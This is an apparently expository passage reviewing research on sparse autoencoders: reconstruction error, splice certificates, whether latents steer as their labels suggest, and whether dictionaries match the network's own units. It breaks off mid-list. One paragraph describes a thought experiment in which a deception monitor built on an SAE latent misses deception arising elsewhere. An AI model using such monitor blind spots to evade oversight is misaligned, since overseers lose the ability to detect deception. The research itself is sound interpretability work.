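The part of the activation that an SAE misses, $a - \hat{a}$, can be partly predicted from the activation itself. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They call the part that the map predicts linear error, and the rest nonlinear error.

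A missing feature produces error that is linear in the activation $a$. If the SAE has no latent for a feature of strength $f$ along the unit vector $d$, and everything else in the activation is at right angles to $d$, then the error is $f d = (d \cdot a)\,d$. Shrinkage also produces linear error, and the reconstructions were about 10% too short. But shrinkage alone doesn't explain the predicted error, because correcting it would mean adding a vector parallel to the activation, and the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation.

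The sparsifying step can produce nonlinear error. A latent with a threshold of 1 outputs zero for a feature of strength 0.9 but reconstructs one of strength 1.1. The error therefore grows with the feature's strength up to the threshold and then drops to zero, which no linear map can reproduce.

In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined, larger dictionaries reduced the linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed about constant as long as L0 did. Letting more latents fire reduced the nonlinear error, as one would expect if thresholds cause much of it. But Engels and colleagues consider a more worrying possibility, that some of this error consists of nonlinear functions of features, which no SAE of this kind could learn. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latents in the same dictionary reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the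 nonlinear part, so poor choices by the encoder are not the main cause of the nonlinear error.

Adding only the linear or only the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B reversed roughly the share of the loss increase that the part's size predicted, with the linear part perhaps doing slightly better. The nonlinear error therefore affects the network's predictions, and enlarging the dictionary at the same sparsity may never remove the loss increase it causes.

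The evidence that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind is weaker. Engels and colleagues took the error from one SAE and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automatic tests of their labels.

### Comparing the error with random noise

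Also in 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small either with their SAE reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. SAEs seemed to be systematically losing something important.

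*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) challenged the random-direction baseline because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while a random direction is equally likely to point any way. Suppose the network reacts to changes in only 192 of its 768 dimensions. A random error has about a quarter of its squared length in those dimensions. An error of the same size that lies entirely within them has about four times as much there, even if it is otherwise random.

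An earlier correction moved each activation towards a randomly generated one with realistic statistics. But moving towards another activation also removes part of the original, and Lee and Heimersheim showed that this removal does extra damage. They instead took the difference between two other activations, real or generated, and moved the original in that direction. On about 2 million tokens, this baseline usually came much closer to the effect of SAE error. The two effects were nearly equal at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers.

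This makes the reconstruction error easier to explain, but the error still does about as much damage as a typical realistic change of the same size to the activation. That is unsurprising because the training loss doesn't measure the effect on later layers. Training the autoencoder to preserve the network's output addresses this problem directly.

These experiments all used SAEs from 2024, and Gurnee's used a small model from 2019. More recent SAEs can leave less error, at least in a narrow field. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 activations from 195,000 medical questions and answers. At the same dictionary sizes, these SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs and recovered more of the loss. The linear error also shrank, so the remaining error was mostly nonlinear. This supports the idea that linear error consists largely of features that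 a general dictionary is too small to include.

### Error terms in circuit analysis

Splice damage is a particular problem for circuit analysis, which traces how latents at one layer affect latents at later layers and finally the output. Such an analysis may need SAEs at many layers at once, and their errors can accumulate until the network no longer performs the task under study. Researchers therefore keep the error as an extra term. For each input, they record $e = a - \hat{a}$ and add it back, so that the later layers receive

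$$\hat{a} + e = a.$$

With the error term added back, the output is exactly right however poor the SAE is. Even an SAE that always returned zero would give the right output, because its error term would be $e = a$. The error term has no label and isn't divided into latents, so any part of the computation that depends on it remains unexplained. Suppose that removing all the latents lowers the score for the right answer by 4 and removing the error term lowers it by 2. If the effects add, the latents account for two thirds of the result. Engels and colleagues describe error terms as large and as an obstacle to interpreting circuits. In their test, latents from earlier components predicted at most about 10% of the error, so tracing the error back to those latents explains little of it.

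The forum post *what is the functional role of sae errors* examines a circuit in Gemma-2-2B that makes a verb agree with its subject when a relative clause separates them. Removing the error terms from the residual stream completely destroyed the model's performance, and restoring a small group of latents in the middle-to-late layers fully recovered it. The post suggests that the errors contain intermediate steps of features that the network builds over several layers. If so, a circuit diagram can show a well-labelled latent near the output whose most important input is an unlabelled error term.

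### What a certificate can guarantee

A splice score describes only the text used to measure it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal try to extend it to new text by calculating a certificate, an upper bound on the original network's expected loss that they derive using the spliced network. They call a certificate non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly.

They first run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of English web text and collect every latent that is ever among the 64 largest on an activation. This gives a pool of latents. On separate text, they then measure

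- $R_{\text{pool}}$, the loss of the spliced network when the SAE may use only latents from the pool
- $\epsilon$, the average absolute difference between the original network's loss and that of the spliced network with all latents available
- $\eta$, the share of passages that need a latent from outside the pool.

If $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses, the original network's expected loss $R$ satisfies

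$$R \le R_{\text{pool}} + \epsilon + \Delta \eta.$$

The original loss exceeds the spliced loss by at most $\epsilon$ on average. Restricting the SAE to the pool changes nothing unless a passage requires a latent outside the pool, in which case the loss changes by at most $\Delta$.

The ordinary loss has no maximum, because the correct token's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average every predicted probability with that of a uniform guess. For Llama-3-8B, this makes $\Delta$ about 16.97 bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). A further term allows for the limited number of test passages and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ passages. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 passages and 95% confidence, the limit is

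$$6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 \approx 7.92 \text{ bits}.$$

The guarantee assumes that the test passages are drawn independently from the same source as the new text, and that the network, the SAE and the pool don't change after the test begins. In the experiments, the source was English web text cut into passages of 32 tokens. The certificates stayed non-vacuous when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but not when every token was random.

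All three networks in the main experiment passed, each with an SAE at one layer. Losses are in bits.

| Network and layer | Test passages | Original loss | Spliced loss | Certificate | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 9.18 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, 12 | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, 30 | 5,008 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 8.24 | 16.97 |

They chose these numbers of passages because a stricter certificate, which allows for every possible pool of the same size, first became non-vacuous at those numbers. This allowance isn't necessary when the pool is fixed in advance, but they include it as a stress test.

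In Llama-3-8B, the result depended strongly on the layer. The last column gives the lowest limit that any number of test passages could produce.

| Layer | Spliced loss | Same most likely token as the original | Lowest possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
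| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

Layers 4 to 16 cannot pass, because their lowest limits are above the 16.97 bits of a uniform guess. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and spliced networks a few layers after each splice. The reconstruction was poor in early layers, and the layers after the splice amplified its error. It was better in late layers, where the error hardly grew. The layers differed much less in GPT-2 Small, so the pattern may be specific to the Llama network and its SAEs. The test may also explain part of the pattern, because it kept 64 latents per activation although the SAEs were trained to use 192.

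The certificate is easy to pass because it only requires beating a uniform guess, which a model using only token frequencies would do. With enough data, it passes at layer 20, although the splice there adds 3.4 bits to the loss. That cuts the correct token's probability to roughly a tenth of its original value on average, and the spliced network agrees with the original on the most likely token only 36% of the time. The limit is also loose, because it counts the splice damage twice, once in the spliced loss and again in $\epsilon$. Measuring the original network directly on 10,000 passages gives a limit of 5.50 bits, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge is tighter. The certificate adds a formal link between the splice measurements and new text of the same kind. The 32-token passages restrict that link further, since SAEs reconstruct the beginning of a text more easily than the rest.

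### Why a perfect splice leaves single latents untested

Even if the spliced network matched the original exactly, the individual latents could be wrong. In the earlier example of two properties that always occur together, an SAE with a latent for each property and an SAE with one merged latent halfway between the two both reconstruct every activation perfectly. Both therefore get a perfect splice score, but at most one of the dictionaries can contain the network's own units.

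The merged latent also shows why the splice test can't establish causal faithfulness. A researcher might label the latent with only the first property, but raising it by 1 raises both properties by 0.71. If the output depends only on the second, the effect comes entirely from the property the label omits. The test can't detect this because it only uses combinations of latents that the SAE produces on real text, where the two properties always occur together.

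Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that randomly reassigning latent values to other latents greatly increased the splice damage, so sparsity and the sizes of the values are not enough to preserve the output. But they point out that a dictionary with no interpretable latents could be just as sensitive to the reassignment.

Combining latents in new ways can also produce activations that the network responds to differently from real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents, imitating some of the latents' statistical and geometric properties. Real activations are surrounded by plateaus, regions where small changes hardly affect GPT-2's output. The artificial activations lacked such plateaus, so the network's response also depends on aspects of how latents combine that the imitated properties don't capture.

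## Does a single autoencoder unit have the effect its label suggests?

When researchers label a latent "French text", they may mean that it fires on French text, or that raising it makes the network write French. Automatic labels are evidence only about when a latent fires. To learn how a latent affects the output, researchers have to change that latent and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

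Two interventions are common. Ablation removes the contribution of latent $i$ from the activation, and steering adds some amount $s$ of its decoder vector:

$$a \to a - z_i d_i \quad \text{(ablation)}, \qquad a \to a + s\, d_i \quad \text{(steering)}.$$

Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Ablation changes the activation only on inputs where the latent fires. Steering can be applied to any input, but a large $s$ can push the activation to values it never takes on real text.

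Let $F$ be a number that summarises the output, such as the score for a French word, and let $g$ be its gradient, the rate at which $F$ changes with each neuron. For small changes, steering with strength $s$ along the latent's decoder vector $d_i$ changes $F$ by about $s\,(d_i \cdot g)$. Ablating the latent changes $F$ by about $-z_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$, where $z_i$ is the latent's activation. The encoder vector affects only $z_i$, which is when and how strongly the latent fires. The effect per unit of activation, $d_i \cdot g$, depends on the decoder vector and the later layers. Ordinary SAE training never uses $g$, so a latent that fires on French text need not make the network write French.

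### Latents that write a feature without detecting it

In the earlier example, a single dimension stores two features as $f_1 - f_2$. An SAE could have a latent for this dimension whose encoder and decoder vectors both equal 1. When only $f_1$ is present, the activation is 1 and the latent fires. When only $f_2$ is present, the activation is −1 and the ReLU returns zero, so the latent cannot detect $f_2$ and ablating the latent has no effect. Yet steering with $s = -1$ on an input with neither feature produces an activation of −1, exactly as if $f_2$ were present.

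*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found this pattern in a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents and matched each feature to the latent with the closest decoder vector, ignoring sign. In the better SAE, all 22 matches had a cosine above 0.90, Bal's threshold for counting a feature as recovered. But two of the matched latents, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired when their matched feature was present alone. In both cases, the network stored the matched feature and another feature in opposite directions, and the latent fired only for the other feature. Steering these two latents in the negative direction raised their matched features in the network's output 310 and 203 times as much as it moved the average other feature. Bal calls such latents read-inert but not write-inert.

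This SAE reconstructed activations well and its latents can't take negative values, so some other latent presumably reconstructs each silent feature. If so, the result partly reflects how features were matched to latents, because a comparison that ignores sign can pick the wrong latent.

The abstract also makes the much more alarming claim that up to 77% of the features passing the 0.90 threshold in a deliberately poor SAE are inert, but the 77% is 17 of all 22 best matches in an early run, and most of those matches were below the threshold. In the rerun, 18 features passed, and 3 of their latents never fired.

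Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small, using eight positive and eight negative prompts per concept. Difference-of-means directions were used in place of the unknown true features. Even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, only 7 concepts had a matching latent. One of those 7 latents never fired, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to 58%. Ablating a matched latent typically affected words for its own concept 1.6 times as much as words for the other concepts, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.3. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher. Its toy example shows that what a latent detects can differ from what it writes, but we don't know how often this happens in language models.

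### A task with known variables

For a few tasks, researchers know fairly well which variables a real network uses. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this behaviour to attention heads that find the repeated name and exclude it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) described each prompt by three variables: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

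They used these variables to build a supervised dictionary. Its vector for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. To change the name to Anna, for example, one subtracts one vector and adds another:

$$a \to a - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Anna}}.$$

Makelov and colleagues compared each dictionary edit with a reference edit, which copied in the activation from a prompt that contained the new value. The two edits led to the same predicted word more than 80% of the time, for every variable and every part of the circuit tested. This was a weak test for the repeated name, because the model often predicted the same word without any edit.

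The SAEs had to make the same edits. For each prompt, a greedy search picked up to $k$ latents to remove or add so that the activation came as close as possible to the reference. The search ignored the latents' labels, so it tested only whether the dictionary contained latents that could make the edit. SAEs trained on prompts from this task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the other name, using up to six latents. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more, and the edit sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. These web-text SAEs did about as well as task-specific SAEs whose decoder vectors were left random.

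The labels gave some information about causal effects. When Makelov and colleagues searched only the latents whose firing best matched a given variable, the task-specific SAEs did not do much worse.

The SAEs struggled partly because they largely missed one variable. At one attention head, the activation contained both the repeated name and the other name, and removing either one changed the output by a similar amount. The SAEs consistently found latents for individual values of the other name but few for the repeated name, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues artificially shrank the other name's vectors, the SAEs found more latents for the repeated name. This is consistent with the reconstruction loss favouring features with larger vectors.

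The comparison favours the supervised dictionary, which was built from the right variables. Makelov and colleagues also didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, and most of the general-purpose ones recovered only 40% to 90% of the loss in a splice test, so the gap may not be as large for better SAEs. The experiment does show that a few vectors were enough to control this behaviour and that the SAEs hadn't found them.

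### Testing latents by their labels

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each model. They sampled 500 concepts for each layer from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts containing each concept. The supervised methods were trained on 144 labelled examples per concept.

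Wu and colleagues used each latent's encoder vector for detection and its decoder vector for steering. For detection, each method had to rank texts with the concept above texts without it. The score is the probability of ranking a random pair, one text of each kind, correctly, so guessing gets 0.5. For steering, a language model judged the responses to ordinary instructions, giving each response 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, picked the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

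| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent with the best detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, a method that jointly trains one direction for detection and steering. For prompting, a language model either judges whether the concept is present or writes an instruction to include it.

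The labelled latents did poorly on both tests. The harmonic mean of the three judgements is zero if any of them is zero, and at least 1 otherwise. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most about one response in six contained the concept, followed the instruction at least partly and was reasonably fluent.

The last two rows of the table show that a latent can detect a concept well without steering well. Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept, whatever its label. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many labels evidently pointed to the wrong latent, but it didn't improve steering at all. The mismatch is even clearer for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents. Its weights are a direction for reading a concept from the activations. The difference of means, a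 direction for writing the concept into them, steered better with the same data.

Some features of the test limit what the SAEs' rank shows. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels favour single words and miss more abstract concepts, so bad labelling explains part of the result. For Gemma-2-2B, they had to use SAEs trained on the model before instruction tuning. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary alone. These limitations do not explain why better detectors failed to steer better.

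### Latents as inputs to a probe

A single latent may not capture a concept that the SAE has spread over several. So in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on groups of latents. They used 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or a named athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they took the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and fitted an L1-penalized logistic regression to them.

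The methods compared with the SAE probes used the original activations: logistic regression with an L2 penalty, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each dataset by its score on validation data, once with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without them, and compared the two choices on test data. Choosing by test score would have favoured whichever side had more methods to try.

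With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not meaningfully improve performance with little training data or very unequal classes. When some training labels were wrong, plain logistic regression did better than a probe on 128 latents. The core results also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

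An earlier Anthropic report found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues show that weak baselines can produce such a result. SAE probes using only the last token beat the baselines on just 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens in the text raised this to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets, but gave the SAE probes access to more tokens than the baselines had. When the baselines could also combine information across tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

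SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, recognising whether a text contained the phrase "living room", a latent labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so "living room in English" would have been a better label. Other labels were wrong. A latent described as firing on the names of researchers and scientific authors separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with a score of 0.989.

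These experiments show that latents are rarely the best detectors for a concept that someone has already labelled. Nobody changed a latent and looked at the network's output, so the experiments don't show whether a latent with an accurate label also has the effect that the label suggests.

### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued in response to AxBench that the problem was how the latents were selected, rather than the latents themselves. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular text, from output features, which recognisably affect what the model writes. One of their latents fires strongly on the word "primary". Steering hard with it makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". This effect is sensible, but the latent's label describes the word that comes before "school"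 in the phrase.

Arad and colleagues score each latent for both roles and find that few latents score highly on both. Computing the output score takes only one run of the network per latent and no examples of the concept. Discarding latents with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times better, which brought it close to supervised methods. This substantially corrects AxBench's ranking. However, if none of the latents for a concept has a high output score, the SAE still offers no way to steer towards it.

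*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also argues that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is a poor method. It finds that latents close to a probe's direction often steer about as well as the top-scoring ones. One explanation is that an SAE can split a concept across several latents. If so, steering with several of them together may help.

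Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether the scores used to pick latents predict the effects of interventions. Their example is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a statistical score ranked first for this task had little effect. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.403, although it changed the activation only a quarter as much. They picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

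They compared two predictions of an intervention's effect. The first, which they call attribution, is the gradient estimate $s\,(d_i \cdot g)$ for steering or $-z_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$ for ablation, averaged over prompts. Ablation happens at every position where the latent fires, so its estimate also adds up the positions. The other prediction comes from a probe that relates the output to the activation's value along $d_i$ across ordinary prompts. They prove that the gap between the predictions has exactly three sources:

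- **The response may be curved.** Suppose the output is 0 for prompts near a value of 0 along $d_i$, 1 for prompts near a value of 2, and flat around both. The probe finds a slope of 0.5, but a small edit to any of these prompts has no effect.
- **Something else may vary with the latent.** If two neurons are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first neuron finds a slope of 1. Changing the first neuron alone does nothing.
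- **Ablation changes some prompts more than others.** Suppose a latent fires with a value of 1 on a tenth of prompts and the output depends on it, with a slope of 1, only on those. The average edit is −0.1 and the average slope is 0.1, which suggests an effect of −0.01. The true average effect is −0.1.

Guo and colleagues measured these gaps on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals or adding numbers. The steering effect predicted by the gradient was typically only 3% to 5% of the effect implied by the probe's slope. When they steered by small steps, the measured effect matched the gradient's prediction almost perfectly. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%.

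The probe did worse than chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe used only the last token, and in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had an effect where it predicted almost none, nearly always because they never fired on that token. The low score therefore reflects many missing predictions, not a tendency to predict the opposite of what happens.

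The choice of latents also changed. Guo and colleagues checked which scores gave the top rank to the latent with the largest steering effect in 28 combinations of model and task, using steps as large as the latent's maximum value. The gradient did so in 16 combinations, the statistical score in 3 and the size of the probe's slope in 1. At five times that step size, the gradient estimate was badly off for most latents, so strong steering still has to be tested by running it.

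How poorly the usual scores predicted the effect is the more informative result, because an estimate of an effect should predict it better than a correlation does. But the experiment measured only how much an intervention changed the log-probability of the correct answer. A latent can change that number a lot without having the effect its label describes, for instance by disrupting the model's recall of facts in general. The work is a preprint from October 2026, whereas the papers by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Arad and colleagues were peer-reviewed at major conferences. It used 1,755 short test prompts, and some of the comparisons between selection methods were planned only after the main results were known.

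### Deleting latents for single words

Existing benchmarks provide little evidence about whether the network needs any particular latent. Several of the eight measures in Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench involve interventions. Targeted probe perturbation, for example, ablates the latents most relevant to a class, such as a profession, and checks whether a probe for that class loses accuracy while probes for other classes don't. This test measures the accuracy of probes, not the network's output. SAEBench's unlearning test does use the output. It suppresses latents associated with hazardous knowledge and checks whether the model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest. But both tests change groups of latents at once.

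Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated individual latents. They concentrated on latents that represent a single word, because the expected effect is then simple to state as a drop in the network's score for that word. They found such latents by looking for decoder vectors much closer to one word's embedding than to any other's. They paired each one with a control latent from the same SAE that had a similar activation strength. They tested seven pairings of a model with an SAE family, covering 208 layers in total.

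Ablation lowered the word's score significantly more than the controls did in 178 of the 208 layers. The effect also remained in eight of nine tests against controls that resembled word embeddings to a similar degree, so it can't be just a consequence of choosing decoder vectors with that resemblance.

Many of the effects were small, however. For latents representing content nouns, which made up just over half of the sample, ablation lowered the score by an average of 0.063, which reduces the word's odds by about 6%. Only 13% of these ablations changed the score by more than 0.1. Ablating latents for numbers had a larger effect, lowering the score by an average of 0.522 and the odds by about 41%. In a separate check on 2,872 latents from SAEs for Llama-type models, 70% of ablations changed the score by more than 0.1. The effects were also much larger in late layers than in early ones. In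 Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, the average fall was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last.

"Necessary" is therefore a strong word for what Cho and colleagues found. Judged from the activation right after the ablation, 96–98% of the words in the Llama-type models kept a rank no worse than about twice their original one, compared with 62–71% in the Gemma-2 models. Cho and colleagues attribute this difference to the SAE families, but the language models also differ, which could explain it too.

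The choice of output is also a problem. If a latent fires on its own word, the network is predicting the next word at that position, so the test measures the score for the same word appearing twice in a row, which the network rarely has to predict. A latent for "primary" might be important because it helps the network predict "school", but the test wouldn't measure that effect. In late layers, some latents may fire just before their word and help to predict it, which would fit the larger effects there. Like the other two tests from 2026, this one is reported in a preprint, though it is by far the broadest, covering 208 layers.

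### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Most of these comparisons start from a concept that a researcher has already chosen. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that this is the wrong use for SAEs. It accepts that they may be worse at detecting or steering known concepts, but claims that their strength is suggesting new ones. A supervised method has to be given the concept first. An auditor might use an SAE to find an unsuspected attribute that biases a model's decisions, and a medical researcher might use one to look for unknown patterns in text that predict a patient's health.

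Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, found a latent that separated human writing from ChatGPT text in one dataset with a score of 0.82. It fired mainly on full stops. On inspecting the data, they found that the generated texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could succeed by checking the punctuation. They later reached the same conclusion without an SAE, by running an ordinary logistic-regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing where it scored highest. But a probe provides one direction that mixes everything useful for the task, while an SAE provides many separate candidates, often already labelled.

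Another latent revealed errors in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It fired on many sentences that were marked as grammatical but looked wrong. When three language models were used to vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from about 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also revealed many of these errors. But on the mislabelled sentences, a classifier using only this latent matched the language models' vote considerably more often than logistic regression did, even though both had been fitted to the faulty labels. This is probably because the latent's direction was fixed before the labels were supplied, so the classifier couldn't adapt much to the wrong ones.

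Discoveries like these are about the dataset, so one can check them by reading the texts, whether or not the network uses the latent. If an auditor wants to know whether an attribute influences the model's decisions, finding a latent that fires on it is a reason to run the intervention but doesn't answer the question.

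## Do the autoencoder's directions come from the network or from the data?

The activations an SAE learns to reconstruct depend on the network's weights and on the input text. A recurring pattern in them may be something the network uses in its computation, or it may just be common in the text. The SAE's loss doesn't distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on the network's later layers.

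Heimersheim's *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives an example in which developers train a language model on text that excludes Wikipedia, and a researcher then trains an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes it. The SAE would probably find a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, even though a direction for that format wouldn't have helped the model during training. The worry is that an SAE finds a direction only because the concept is common in the SAE's training text. Using the model's own training text for the SAE wouldn't remove this worry, since a network doesn't have to use every common concept. It would be harmless if the SAE missed a feature because its training text lacked the concept.

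The difference matters when someone relies on a latent for monitoring. In another of Heimersheim's thought experiments, an SAE trained on a model's activations during games of Civilization and Risk finds a latent for strategic deception. The model uses a broader feature, something like "power dynamics", and the deceptive moves in these games happen to cluster in one direction. A monitor built on the latent would miss deception that arises from the broader feature in other settings.

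### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Even if every pattern in the activations mattered to the network, the activations might not determine how to divide them into units. Take a network with two neurons, in which the first stores an animal's size and the second its furriness:

| Animal | Activation |
|---|---|
| Bear | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Elephant | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Mouse | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Lizard | (−0.8, −0.6) |

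One possible dictionary has a latent for each animal. Another has latents for "big" (1, 0), "small" (−1, 0), "furry" (0, 1) and "hairless" (0, −1). Both have four latents and can rebuild every activation exactly. For each activation, the animal dictionary needs one latent with a value of 1, while the attribute dictionary needs two latents whose values add up to 1.4. SAE training therefore favours the animal dictionary.

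A later neuron with weights (1, 0) would read only size. It is simple in terms of attributes, but in terms of animals it depends on all four latents. In a second network, the later neuron could instead fire when the activation's value along the elephant direction exceeds 0.5. It would fire only for elephants, because the elephant has a value of 1 along that direction and the bear, the next highest, has only 0.28. This neuron is simple in terms of animals but complicated in terms of attributes. The activations the SAE is trained on are identical in the two networks, so it would learn the same dictionary for both. We can tell which dictionary matches the computation only from the later neuron's weights.

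A network can also contain both kinds of neuron. Bushnaq's *The features a model thinks in do not need to form a basis* describes a language model that stores 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, one for each attribute. Some circuits look up facts about a particular animal, while others use attributes, for instance to infer that a furry animal may cause problems for people with allergies. Circuits about houses or economies may also use the size attribute. A circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections if the dictionary lists animals, and a circuit that stores a fact about cats has fifty connections if the dictionary lists attributes.

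Including both sets in one dictionary doesn't solve the problem. If $c_i$ and $c'_j$ are the strengths of the animals and attributes, and $f_i$ and $f'_j$ their directions, then

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j.$$

Each sum equals the whole activation, so adding them gives $2a$. Halving every strength corrects the total, but then no latent has the value that a circuit reads. A circuit that reads "elephant" would get half its input from the elephant latent and the other half from fifty attribute latents.

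Some commenters replied that the attributes are the real units in this example and the animals are just common combinations of them. The model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes, so it couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit if both had the same ones. Bushnaq accepts that the model can't separate an elephant from its usual attributes, but it can still add "tiny" to "elephant" and read both, with interference of about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14. More importantly, some circuits respond specifically to the elephant direction, and a description in terms of attributes hides this. One could equally call the neurons the real units, since every direction is a combination of neurons, but that wouldn't make the circuits easier to understand.

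Another commenter imagined training the model further to learn which animals' names score well in Scrabble. New circuits would use a version of "elephant" that includes this attribute while old circuits kept using the original, so the model would no longer have a single elephant feature. Bushnaq answered that directions can shift during further training in any model, and that a good tool should show two related features in such a case. He later said he had partly misread the objection.

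The example proves that features can each have a direction without together forming a dictionary for the activations, but not that this happens in real language models. Bushnaq thinks it is common, because a model has many circuits and there is little reason for them to share one set of units, but he presents this as a guess.

Interventions can rule out directions that have no effect, but they don't always identify the units the network uses. In the two-neuron network whose later neuron reads only size, steering along the elephant direction raises the size by 0.8, so the output changes much as the label "elephant" predicts. Steering along the bear direction changes the output by the same amount. A researcher who tested only the elephant latent would not discover that the network treats the two animals alike.

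Heimersheim describes a view on which SAEs are simply a useful way to describe and manipulate activations. On this view, a latent for elephants could be valuable even if the network uses attributes rather than a unit for elephants, because a reader learns which concepts the activations contain. This is reasonable, but it gives up structural faithfulness, the claim that the latents are the network's own units.

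### SAEs trained on random networks

These arguments are about what could go wrong. To find out whether the usual scores would reveal it, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions:

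- the normal trained network
- a network with random values in every weight matrix, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained values
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- the network as it was before its first training step
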